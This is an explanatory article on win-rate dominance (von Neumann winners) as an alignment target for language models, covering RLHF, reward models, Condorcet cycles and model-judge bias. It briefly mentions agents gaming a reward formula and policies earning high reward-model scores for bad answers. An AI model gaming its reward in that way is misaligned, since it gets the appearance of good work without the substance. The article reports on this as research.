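# Win-rate dominance as an alignment target: policies that no alternative beats in pairwise comparison

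## Comparisons, policies and win rates

Win-rate dominance is a proposed target for a late stage of language model training. A model has it if, against every other model in some stated class, raters prefer its answers at least half the time. A language model first learns to continue text, mostly from the web, and at that point it makes a poor assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave a large model at this stage the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore fine-tune the model by training it further on material that reflects what they want from it. Some of this material consists of comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same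 question.

A *prompt* is the text a model receives, either a single question or the whole conversation so far. A *response* is the text it returns. The same model will often return different responses to the same prompt, because it draws each piece of text at random from a set of probabilities. We can therefore describe a model by its *policy*, the rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The probability of response y to prompt x is written π(y | x). Two networks of different sizes have the same policy if they give every response the same probability. Fine-tuning a network changes these probabilities, so it produces a different policy.

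### Why training uses comparisons

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. Writing a formula for that reward is hard. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), ask what formula would suit a household robot or a car in city traffic, and they collect cases of formulas that went wrong, such as game-playing agents that quit early to avoid losing points. Open-ended conversation is harder still, because people are much better at recognising an acceptable answer than at defining one. They judge answers by tacit knowledge and by trade-offs they could not spell out, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

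*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people can train a behavior by recognizing it, without writing a formula for it. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that looked better. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make.

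One reason to ask raters for comparisons rather than marks out of ten is that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Christiano and colleagues reported this from experience. Their experiment comparing the two kinds of feedback did not test human consistency, because a program that knew the true reward supplied either exact scores or comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, but neither kind of feedback was consistently better on Atari games.

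Raters are now commonly asked for comparisons, though many collection forms also let them mark how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points. The training code then reduces the mark to a plain choice. Comparing answers is also less work for the rater than writing a model answer, but it provides less information. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, since both answers may be wrong and one of them less so.

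### The preference probability

Write P(y ≻ y′ | x) for the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. By convention the two directions sum to one:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1.$$

Ties would break this rule, so a tie counts as half a vote for each response. If 50 raters out of 100 choose y, 30 choose y′ and 20 call it a tie, the preference probability is 0.6 for y over y′ and 0.4 for y′ over y. A response compared with itself has a preference probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues handled ties this way, but discarded pairs that a rater felt unable to compare.

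Suppose P, the probability that y is preferred to y′, is 0.7. One possibility is that a single rater wavers and would pick y seven times out of ten. Then there may well be a fact about which response is better, and the three choices of y′ are mistakes. Christiano and colleagues built something like this into their method by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Another possibility is that 70% of people firmly prefer y and 30% just as firmly prefer y′, in which case it would be wrong to treat the minority's votes as errors. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines P by the choice of a randomly selected human, which allows for real disagreement. Halpern and colleagues object that standard methods treat conflicting votes as noisy observations of one shared truth.

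The statistics that developers usually publish cannot separate these cases. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, reports that two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair of responses split the labellers in the same proportion, the preference probability would be near 0.84, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. But the agreement rate would be the same whether each labeller wavers or the labellers fall into fixed camps. To tell which is true, developers would have to ask the same labeller the same question twice, because labellers in fixed camps would repeat their answers while those who waver often wouldn't.

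The rater may also be a language model. A developer gives it the prompt and both responses and asks which is better. This is much cheaper than using people, since Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more and a model's at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy with little bias, whereas a model's are consistent but biased. One known bias is that models favour their own responses. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026), which fits scores to comparisons among several models, may contain an example. GPT models consistently came out on top on a benchmark where GPT-4 did some of the judging, but not on a second dataset. Favouritism by the judge would explain this, but so might other differences between the datasets. When a model is the judge, P describes that model's choices, and how closely they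 match anyone else's preferences needs to be checked against people.

### The win rate between two policies

To compare two policies, draw a prompt, draw one response from each policy, and ask a rater to choose. The *win rate* of π over π′ is the chance that the rater prefers the response from π. As a formula, with 𝔼 standing for an average,

$$W(\pi, \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

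Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and there are only two possible responses, a short one and a long one. Raters prefer the short one with probability 0.8. Policy π gives the short response 90% of the time, and policy π′ gives it half the time.

| Response from π | Response from π′ | Chance of this pair | Preference probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | short | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
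| short | long | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.360 |
| long | short | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
| long | long | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The products add up to 0.62, so π wins on this prompt. The second prompt is a request to explain inflation. Here π never includes an example, π′ always does, and raters prefer the version with an example 60% of the time, so π's win rate is 0.4. If the two prompts are equally common, the overall win rate of π is 0.51 and it is narrowly ahead. If people ask about inflation twice as often as about eggs, the overall win rate drops to about 0.47 and π loses. Only the mix of prompts has changed, and any claim that one policy beats another assumes some such mix.

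A policy's win rate depends on its opponent. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Every policy scores exactly one half against itself, and the win rates W(π, π′) and W(π′, π) always sum to one.

Developers estimate a policy's win rate from samples. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses 1,000 prompts held back from training. The new policy and a baseline each answer every prompt, a simulated rater gives the probability that the new policy's answer is preferred, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. Human raters usually give a single vote per pair, so chance affects the result more. With 1,000 votes, two evenly matched policies could come out at 47% or 53%.

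*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives a reason to average in this way. It proves that only the win rate, and variants that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging, meet two requirements. First, when there is one prompt and one fixed response per side, the evaluation must rise with the preference probability. Second, it must weight each prompt and each response by how often it occurs. The variants are a loophole, because an increasing function could count a lopsided victory for much more than a narrow one. The result also applies only if comparisons are all we have to go on, which someone who distrusts comparisons will not accept.

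### How ordinary RLHF works

Most training on comparisons turns them into scores and then trains the policy to score well, rather than optimizing a win rate directly. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert writes that it is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It remains the main tool for qualities that no program can check. RLHF starts from a model already trained on example answers and has three steps.

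The first step is to collect comparisons. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors did the labelling work, and the comparisons covered some 33,000 prompts. To save time, the contractors ranked four to nine responses at once, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs.

The second step is to fit a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and one response and returns a single number r(x, y). Fitting it requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

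$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73 and a lead of three points about 0.95. Chess likewise uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. After training, the InstructGPT reward models predicted about 72% of labellers' choices correctly, or 70% for labellers whose votes were not used in training. Labellers agreed with one another at a similar rate.

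The Bradley–Terry assumption is strong. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, raters prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. Bradley–Terry then implies that they prefer A to C with probability 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 ≈ 3.5). If the real figure for A against C is 0.55, no set of scores reproduces all three probabilities. The reward model can only fit them approximately, and in the ideal case it ranks responses by their average win rate against the pool they were compared with. The win rate doesn't depend on this assumption and requires only the pairwise preference probabilities, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) states explicitly.

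The third step trains the policy to produce responses with high scores, with a brake on how far it can move. Writing π_ref for the starting model, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty*, the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the new policy matches the starting model, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely have given. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from the starting model may get high scores for bad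 answers. Without the penalty, the policy may also end up giving only a handful of top-scoring responses.

The weight τ controls how closely the policy stays to the reference policy π_ref. The policy that maximises the expression above gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). If two responses start out equally likely and differ by one point of reward, the better one ends up with 73% of their combined probability when τ = 1. When τ = 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Halpern and colleagues warn that a small error in the scores can therefore turn into a very large difference in what the model does. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons under the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

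A reward model replaces a table of pairwise preferences with one score per response. The score is convenient, but raters never gave it, and anything in their choices that doesn't fit a single scale is lost before the policy starts to train. Munos and colleagues propose training a model to predict the pairwise preference directly from both responses, then looking for a policy that no alternative beats, meaning one that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

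## The policy that no other policy beats

To find such a policy, judge every candidate by its worst matchup. Take a policy, look for the opponent against which its win rate is lowest, and write that win rate down. Then choose the policy with the highest number. Munos and colleagues state the target this way:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;W(\pi,\pi').$$

We take the inner minimum over the opponents π′ and the outer maximum over our own choice π. The highest worst-case win rate is exactly one half, so π* has win-rate dominance. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) named such a policy a *von Neumann winner*, after the mathematician whose theorem guarantees that one exists. Voting theorists call it a *maximal lottery*, and papers on language models call it a Nash policy or a minimax winner.

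The formula describes a game in which one player picks π and the other picks π′. Each receives their policy's win rate against the other's, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. If both pick π*, neither can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a *Nash equilibrium*.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 80% of the time. The majority preferences run in a circle, which can happen even when each rater has a consistent ranking. Any policy that always gives the same response therefore loses to some other policy, but a policy that varies its response can do better.

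| Policy | Win rate against always A | Against always B | Against always C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Always C | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A 1/3, B 1/2, C 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row is the von Neumann winner. It answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, chosen so that all three of its win rates are one half. Against an opponent that always answers A, B's win rate is 0.1 below one half and C's is 0.3 above it, so the two balance when b = 3c. Against an opponent that always answers B, A's win rate is 0.1 above one half and C's is 0.2 below it, so a = 2c. The probabilities must add up to one, so a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6. These also balance against an opponent that always answers C, where A's win rate is 0.3 below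 one half and B's is 0.2 above it.

C gets the smallest share even though it wins by the largest margin. Giving C more often would raise the policy's win rate against A, but an opponent that always answers B would then beat the policy.

An opponent that mixes its responses also ties with the von Neumann winner, because its win rate is an average of three win rates of one half. So in this example the von Neumann winner ties with every policy and beats none. Munos and colleagues describe their target in the abstract as a policy whose responses consistently win against any competitor's, which is too strong. Their formal definition allows for ties by counting a win rate of exactly one half as a win. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, call the property "non-domination", which fits better because it means only that no policy beats this one. The von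 Neumann winner does beat every other policy when a single response wins a majority against each other response, because it then always gives that response.

Cai and colleagues measure how far a policy is from the target by its *duality gap*. Without a KL penalty, this is the highest win rate any opponent achieves against the policy minus the policy's lowest win rate. Always answering B has a gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the equal mixture about 0.07, and the von Neumann winner zero. A policy with a gap of ε wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of its comparisons against every opponent. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses the same measure for a method that samples from an existing model and is meant to achieve a small gap on the given prompt.

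### Why the value is one half

No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because its opponent could be an exact copy of itself, and the two would tie. This is true whatever the raters prefer.

It takes more work to show that some policy reaches one half. In most contests it helps to choose second. If both players in the example had to commit to a single response, the second player could always pick the one that beats the first. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that this advantage disappears when the players choose probabilities instead:

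$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} W(\pi,\pi') \;=\; \min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi} W(\pi,\pi').$$

The opponent chooses second on the left side, and we choose second on the right. Suppose that no policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. Then the left side is below one half, so the right side is too, and there is some policy π′ against which every policy wins less than half the time. But π′ wins exactly half the time against itself, which is a contradiction. So at least one policy has a win rate of one half or more against every opponent.

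In this form the theorem needs a finite set of responses. Language models meet this condition because a response is a string of limited length from a limited vocabulary. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a lottery over all strings up to some maximum length. It tests a policy only against single responses, which is enough because a mixed opponent can't do better than the best response in its mixture. Linear programming finds the solution quickly for a short list of responses, but the list of all possible strings is far too long for this method.

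The theorem also requires the win rate of a mixture to be the average of the win rates of its ingredients. This holds by definition when a rater sees one response from each policy and judges only those two. It can fail when people judge policies as wholes. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two policies for driving an autonomous car, one comfortable and one fast. 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy to the fast one, yet a majority prefers a half-and-half mixture to either. Similarly, someone who has used a chatbot for a month may dislike or enjoy getting a different answer each time they ask, and single comparisons would not reveal either preference.

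A set of preferences may have more than one von Neumann winner. If raters split evenly between two responses, every mixture of the two qualifies, and the target gives no reason to choose among them. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, note that the solution is almost always unique. This may hold less often for language models, because many of their possible responses differ only in wording that raters would not notice. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for both players, which makes the solution unique but also changes it.

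The limit of one half applies only when each side submits a single response. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that a model offering the user k responses can guarantee a win rate of k/(k+1) on every prompt against any opponent that offers one, so two responses are enough for two-thirds. The reason is again symmetry. Suppose k+1 players each submit one response and the user's favourite wins. If they all use the same equilibrium policy, each wins 1/(k+1) of the time and none can gain by changing alone. An opponent facing k copies of that policy therefore wins at most 1/(k+1) of the time.

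### How it differs from similar ideas

Despite its name, win-rate dominance is much weaker than having a *dominant strategy* in game theory. A dominant strategy does at least as well as every other choice, whatever the opponent does, whereas the von Neumann winner only guarantees a win rate of at least one half. Against an opponent that always answers A, it wins 50% of the time, while always answering C would win 80%. Even a policy that beats all its rivals need not be dominant. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, but B beats C 90% of the time. Always answering A is then the von Neumann winner, although B does better against C. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the von Neumann winner is also dominant, because a response with a higher score has a better chance against every opponent.

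*Stochastic dominance* compares two policies by the quality of their responses. One policy dominates another if, for every quality threshold, it is at least as likely to reach it. This requires measuring all responses on a common scale, which win rates do not require. If raters choose by that scale, a policy that stochastically dominates another also wins at least half of their comparisons. But a policy can win at least half of the comparisons without stochastically dominating the other. Suppose one policy always produces responses of quality 2, while another produces quality 1 in 60% of cases and quality 10 in the rest. The first wins 60% of comparisons, but the second is more likely to reach any threshold from 3 to 10.

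A policy can have a high win rate against one opponent and still lose to another. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) observes that benchmarks in the style of AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat models, often compare a model with a single strong one such as GPT-4. If the benchmark opponent always answered A, the best entry would always answer C and win 80% of the time, but it would lose 70% of its comparisons with a model that always answers B. Cai and colleagues make the same point about methods that train against a fixed opponent, which don't guarantee good performance against stronger ones.

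An experiment by Munos and colleagues may be an example of this. They trained models to summarise text, with a large language model as the judge. One model, trained only to beat the starting model, did so in 94% of comparisons, but a model trained by ordinary RLHF beat it in 85%. However, the RLHF model also beat the starting model in 99% of comparisons. This weakens the evidence, because it means the first model wasn't the best against the opponent it was trained to beat. It may have trained badly, especially since Munos and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method separately.

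A win-rate dominant policy can still fail to satisfy some raters. Suppose 51% of raters always prefer a formal reply and 49% always prefer an informal one. The von Neumann winner always replies formally, so the 49% never get the reply they prefer. A dominant policy can also fall short on some standards of judgment. In Bhatia and colleagues' example, the comfortable car wins on comfort and the fast one wins on speed, and no mixture of the two wins at least half of its comparisons on both.

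In the earlier example about eggs and inflation, one policy won overall despite losing on the prompt about inflation. Whether a von Neumann winner can also lose on some prompts depends on which alternatives we allow.

### Which alternatives count

We first assume that any policy is allowed, so the response to one prompt doesn't limit the response to another. The strongest opponent is then the one that does best against our policy on each prompt separately. We can therefore solve each prompt on its own, and no policy beats the resulting policy on any prompt. In the egg and inflation example, this policy gives the short answer about eggs and includes an example when explaining inflation. The mix of prompts no longer matters, provided that each prompt has some chance of occurring. Munos and colleagues make this assumption and carry out their main proof for one prompt at a time.

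A network of limited size may not be able to treat every prompt separately. For example, a small model might have to use one style throughout, either brief or detailed. Suppose raters prefer the brief answer about eggs 80% of the time and the detailed answer about inflation 60% of the time. If the two prompts are equally common, the brief style wins (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 60% of comparisons, so it is the von Neumann winner in this class even though raters usually prefer the detailed style on inflation. If more than three-quarters of the prompts were about inflation, the detailed style would win instead. The winner in a restricted class therefore depends partly on the choice of prompts, and a policy that no alternative beats overall may still be consistently worse on one category of questions.

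Restricting the class can also leave it without any von Neumann winner. If a developer may only release a model that always answers A, always answers B or always answers C, each model loses to another, and the best guaranteed win rate is 0.4. The existence proof fails here because the minimax theorem requires the class to contain every mixture of its members. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) assumes that it does. Any mixture of policies is then equivalent to a single policy in the class that gives each response its average probability.

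The set of all policies satisfies this assumption, but the set of networks of a given size may not. Two networks may fit within the size limit even though no network of that size can reproduce a fifty-fifty mixture of them. The same problem arises in *MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data* (2025), which models two sides choosing political candidates, with each side picking its candidate's attributes independently of one another. A mixture of an old rural candidate and a young urban one never produces an old urban candidate, but picking age and location independently sometimes would. The class therefore lacks some mixtures and may not contain an equilibrium.

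The failure may be slight for neural networks. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* that a mixture of a fairly small number of networks comes close to an equilibrium, and that one larger network can imitate the mixture. They apply the result to image generators and to games such as StarCraft II, not to language models. The guarantee also covers only opponents of the original, smaller size, so a rival as large as the winner might still beat it.

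A developer could instead keep several networks and choose one at random for each answer. The developer has to choose again each time because, if it released only one network, competitors could look for a policy that beats it.

Even when a von Neumann winner exists, training is not guaranteed to find it without further assumptions. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the win rate is a simple function of the response probabilities but a complicated function of the network's parameters, which training adjusts.

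The guarantee depends on the probabilities with which users actually receive each response, so developers can also lose it after training through the way they turn probabilities into text. A common setting makes a model favour its likeliest output. In the three-response example, a model that always gives its likeliest response always answers B, and an opponent that always answers A beats it 60% of the time. The loss is smaller with milder settings. Halving the *temperature* setting for a one-word response squares the three probabilities and rescales them, which raises the share of B from 50% to 64%. An opponent that always answers A then wins 54% of the time.

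In experiments the class of alternatives is usually a short list. One of the models that Munos and colleagues trained towards the von Neumann winner beat all 13 others in their summarisation test, with a win rate of 53% in its closest contest. According to the test's judge, it was therefore the von Neumann winner among those 14 models, though a model outside the list might still beat it.

### Where the idea came from

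Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras (1965) with introducing maximal lotteries as a way to combine voters' rankings. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, developed them into a full procedure that uses the ballots to construct a lottery society likes at least as much as any other, then draws the winner from it. Fishburn supplied axioms to justify the procedure and showed that it never picks an alternative if another is better for some voters and worse for none. Several other researchers independently arrived at the same rule.

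Dudík and colleagues came to the idea from search engines, which can show a user a blend of two rankings and record which one gets the clicks. Earlier work on such *dueling bandits*, where a learner repeatedly tries two options and sees only which one wins, had mostly assumed that some option beats all the others. They dropped that assumption. They also compared whole policies, which can respond differently to different queries, instead of single options, and designed algorithms for policy classes far too large to search one policy at a time.

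*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) extended the target to tasks that involve a series of actions, with raters comparing the complete series, and showed that existing methods for solving two-player games could find it in this setting. In the same year, Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Swamy and colleagues used the game's symmetry. Since both players can use the same policy at equilibrium, a single model can train against itself, without a second model as its opponent.

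Maura-Rivero and colleagues then proved that this kind of training approximates maximal lotteries. The properties that voting theorists have proved for maximal lotteries therefore apply to the training target, but a trained model has them only to the extent that it comes close to that target.

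## Condorcet winners, cycles and mixed policies

A von Neumann winner may always give the same response or mix several, depending on the majority preferences between responses. A *Condorcet winner* is a single response that a majority prefers to every other response. There can be at most one, because two would have to beat each other.

If a Condorcet winner exists, the von Neumann winner always gives it. Call the response c, and take any policy π that gives c with a probability below one. Against an opponent that always answers c, this policy ties when it answers c and wins less than half the time when it answers anything else:

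$$W(\pi, \text{always } c) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi(c) \;+\; \sum_{y \neq c} \pi(y)\,P(y \succ c) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

So every other policy loses to "always c", and only "always c" has win-rate dominance. The size of the majorities makes no difference.

### How consistent raters produce a cycle

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and there are three responses: a sentence (A), a paragraph (B) and a full page (C). One rater wants to read as little as possible and ranks them A, B, C. A second wants a paragraph but would rather have too much than too little, and ranks them B, C, A. A third wants a thorough explanation or, failing that, a very quick one, and ranks them C, A, B.

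Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but each majority consists of a different pair of raters. The preferences are symmetric across the three responses, so the von Neumann winner gives each response a third of the time.

The cycle depends on the rater who dislikes the middle option. If every rater had a favourite length and liked responses less the further they were from it, a response of the median rater's favourite length would be a Condorcet winner. The median rater and everyone who favours shorter responses would choose it over any longer one, while the median rater and everyone who favours longer responses would choose it over any shorter one.

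A Condorcet winner can exist even when other responses form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) give an example with four responses in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, which the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted. Three of the responses form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes, so the von Neumann winner always gives the fourth response.

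The *Smith set* is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. In the example about the sky, the set contains all three responses, and adding a rude refusal that lost to each of them would not change it.

If there are no ties, the von Neumann winner never gives a response from outside the Smith set. If a policy did so 20% of the time, an opponent could beat it by copying only the other 80% of its distribution, scaled up to 100%. When the policy answers from inside the set, both sides draw from the same distribution and tie on average. When it answers from outside, it loses to whatever the opponent gives, so its overall win rate is below one half.

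If the set has three members, each gets some of the probability, but in a larger set some members may get none. Liu and colleagues show this with four responses, where every majority is two-thirds. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so all four are in the set. C also beats A, and B beats D. The von Neumann winner mixes A, B and C equally and never gives D, and this mixture beats D five times out of nine.

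### What a score can represent

Liu and colleagues require only that, for any two responses, a reward model gives the higher score to the one a majority prefers. They don't assume that the sizes of the majorities follow the Bradley–Terry formula or any other. They prove that, without ties, such scores exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no scores can match these results, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. If there is no cycle, we can construct matching scores. Some response must be unbeaten, because otherwise we could keep stepping from each response to one that beats it, and on a finite list we would eventually return to a response we had already visited, which would be a cycle. We give the unbeaten response the highest score, remove it from the list and repeat. Checking responses three at a time is enough to rule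 out cycles, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, without ties, the von Neumann winner is mixed exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. In that case, every fixed response loses to some other response. A mixture of only two responses also loses, to a policy that always gives whichever of the two the majority prefers. A mixed solution therefore contains at least three responses.

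### How often random rankings produce cycles

To estimate how common cycles are, Liu and colleagues assume that each of m labellers independently draws a complete ranking of n responses. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general version, which they call the Luce model, each response has a weight. The labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to weight, then picks the second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, however many responses there are.

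With three or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle is then at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants whose values the theorem leaves open. For three labellers and equally likely rankings, a short calculation shows what this means in practice. Three labellers can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these are cycles, or one in 18. A list of 100 responses contains 33 separate groups of three, and the rankings within different groups are independent. The chance that none of the groups is a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15%. So at least one cycle appears at least 85% of the time, and with 300 responses the figure is over 99%.

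Condorcet winners become rare more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their probability shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of labellers, rounded up. With three labellers this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses makes a Condorcet winner about ten times rarer. With five labellers it becomes about 22 times rarer, and with any even number about 100 times. For three labellers and equally likely rankings, the probability itself works out at 94% with three responses, about 26% with 100 and about 3% with 10,000.

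The probability of a Condorcet winner still goes to zero even if somewhat under half of the labellers have arbitrary rankings, provided those rankings are independent of the others. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, and that training towards the von Neumann winner will usually produce varied answers. Whether this variety would preserve minority views, as they also expect, is a separate question.

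### Are preferences like random rankings?

The theorems count cycles among the votes of a fixed panel. In the Luce model, the chance that a labeller ranks one response above another is given by the Bradley–Terry formula, which divides the first response's weight by the sum of the two weights. If we instead polled an unlimited population of such labellers, and no two weights were equal, there would be no cycles. The response with the largest weight would be the Condorcet winner, and a reward model could represent every preference exactly.

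The cycles appear because the panel stays the same size while the number of pairs grows, so some of the votes go the wrong way by chance. A preference probability instead describes a rater drawn at random from the whole population. For a developer who wants to know about that population, the theorems are a reason to be wary of small panels, but they do not show that the population's preferences are cyclic. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of labellers and responses grow together.

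The result also depends heavily on the limits on the weights. Suppose one response has a thousand times the weight of each rival. With a thousand rivals, a labeller ranks it first about half the time, but with a million rivals only 0.1% of the time. The model thus assumes an endless supply of new responses, each with a real chance against the best existing one. Most strings of text are nonsense that every labeller would put last, so adding them cannot displace a Condorcet winner. Many of the remaining strings are paraphrases of one another. A labeller who likes one version will usually like the next, but the model draws their places in the ranking independently.

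The model could also underestimate how often cycles occur. It has no groups of raters with opposed tastes, like those in the example about the sky, so it leaves out the cycles that persist however many people vote. Liu and colleagues allowed for such groups by simulating different ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. But this figure depends on treating every division as equally likely, and there is no particular reason to do so.

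Labellers also compare far fewer responses than the theorems assume, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The InstructGPT labellers ranked at most nine at a time. Even if three people ranked nine responses at random, there would be a Condorcet winner about 70% of the time.

### Cycles in measured preferences

There is little evidence on how often people's preferences form cycles. Liu and colleagues cite Kurrild-Klitgaard's 2001 description of a cycle in a large electorate, but they give no rate for people comparing a chatbot's answers. Measuring that rate would require many votes, since it takes several hundred on a pair to tell a preference probability of 0.55 from an even split. Developers often collect only one vote per pair, and with so few votes, noise alone creates cycles. If three responses are equally good and a coin flip decides each comparison, two of the eight possible outcomes are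 cycles, so a quarter of such trios would look cyclic.

Model judges are easier to study because repeating a comparison takes little effort. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare existing answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval. The answers came from four trios of models, some far apart in quality and some close. Judges often favour an answer because of whether it appears first or second (*position bias*), so the researchers showed the judge each pair twice in each order and averaged the resulting probabilities to get its preference.

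In the headline figures, any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, and an instruction is "non-transitive" if its wins, losses and ties do not fit a ranking. Without this tie band, only strict cycles count as non-transitive.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, strict cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, strict cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
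| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One ahead, two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two close, one behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The strict figures measure cycles better. If a judge prefers A to B with probability 52%, B to C with 52% and A to C with 54%, these preferences fit a single scale, but the tie band turns them into two ties and a win, which counts as non-transitive. With the tie band, the weaker judge is much less transitive, as Xu and colleagues conclude, but the strict figures show no clear difference between the two judges.

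Most of the strict cycles also seem to come from position bias. In the closest trio, GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 23 instructions, and on 22 of them at least one of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. On the 217 instructions where its verdicts were stable for all three pairs, it produced only one cycle. This doesn't prove that position bias caused the other 22, because stable verdicts tend to come from answers of clearly different quality, where we would expect few cycles anyway.

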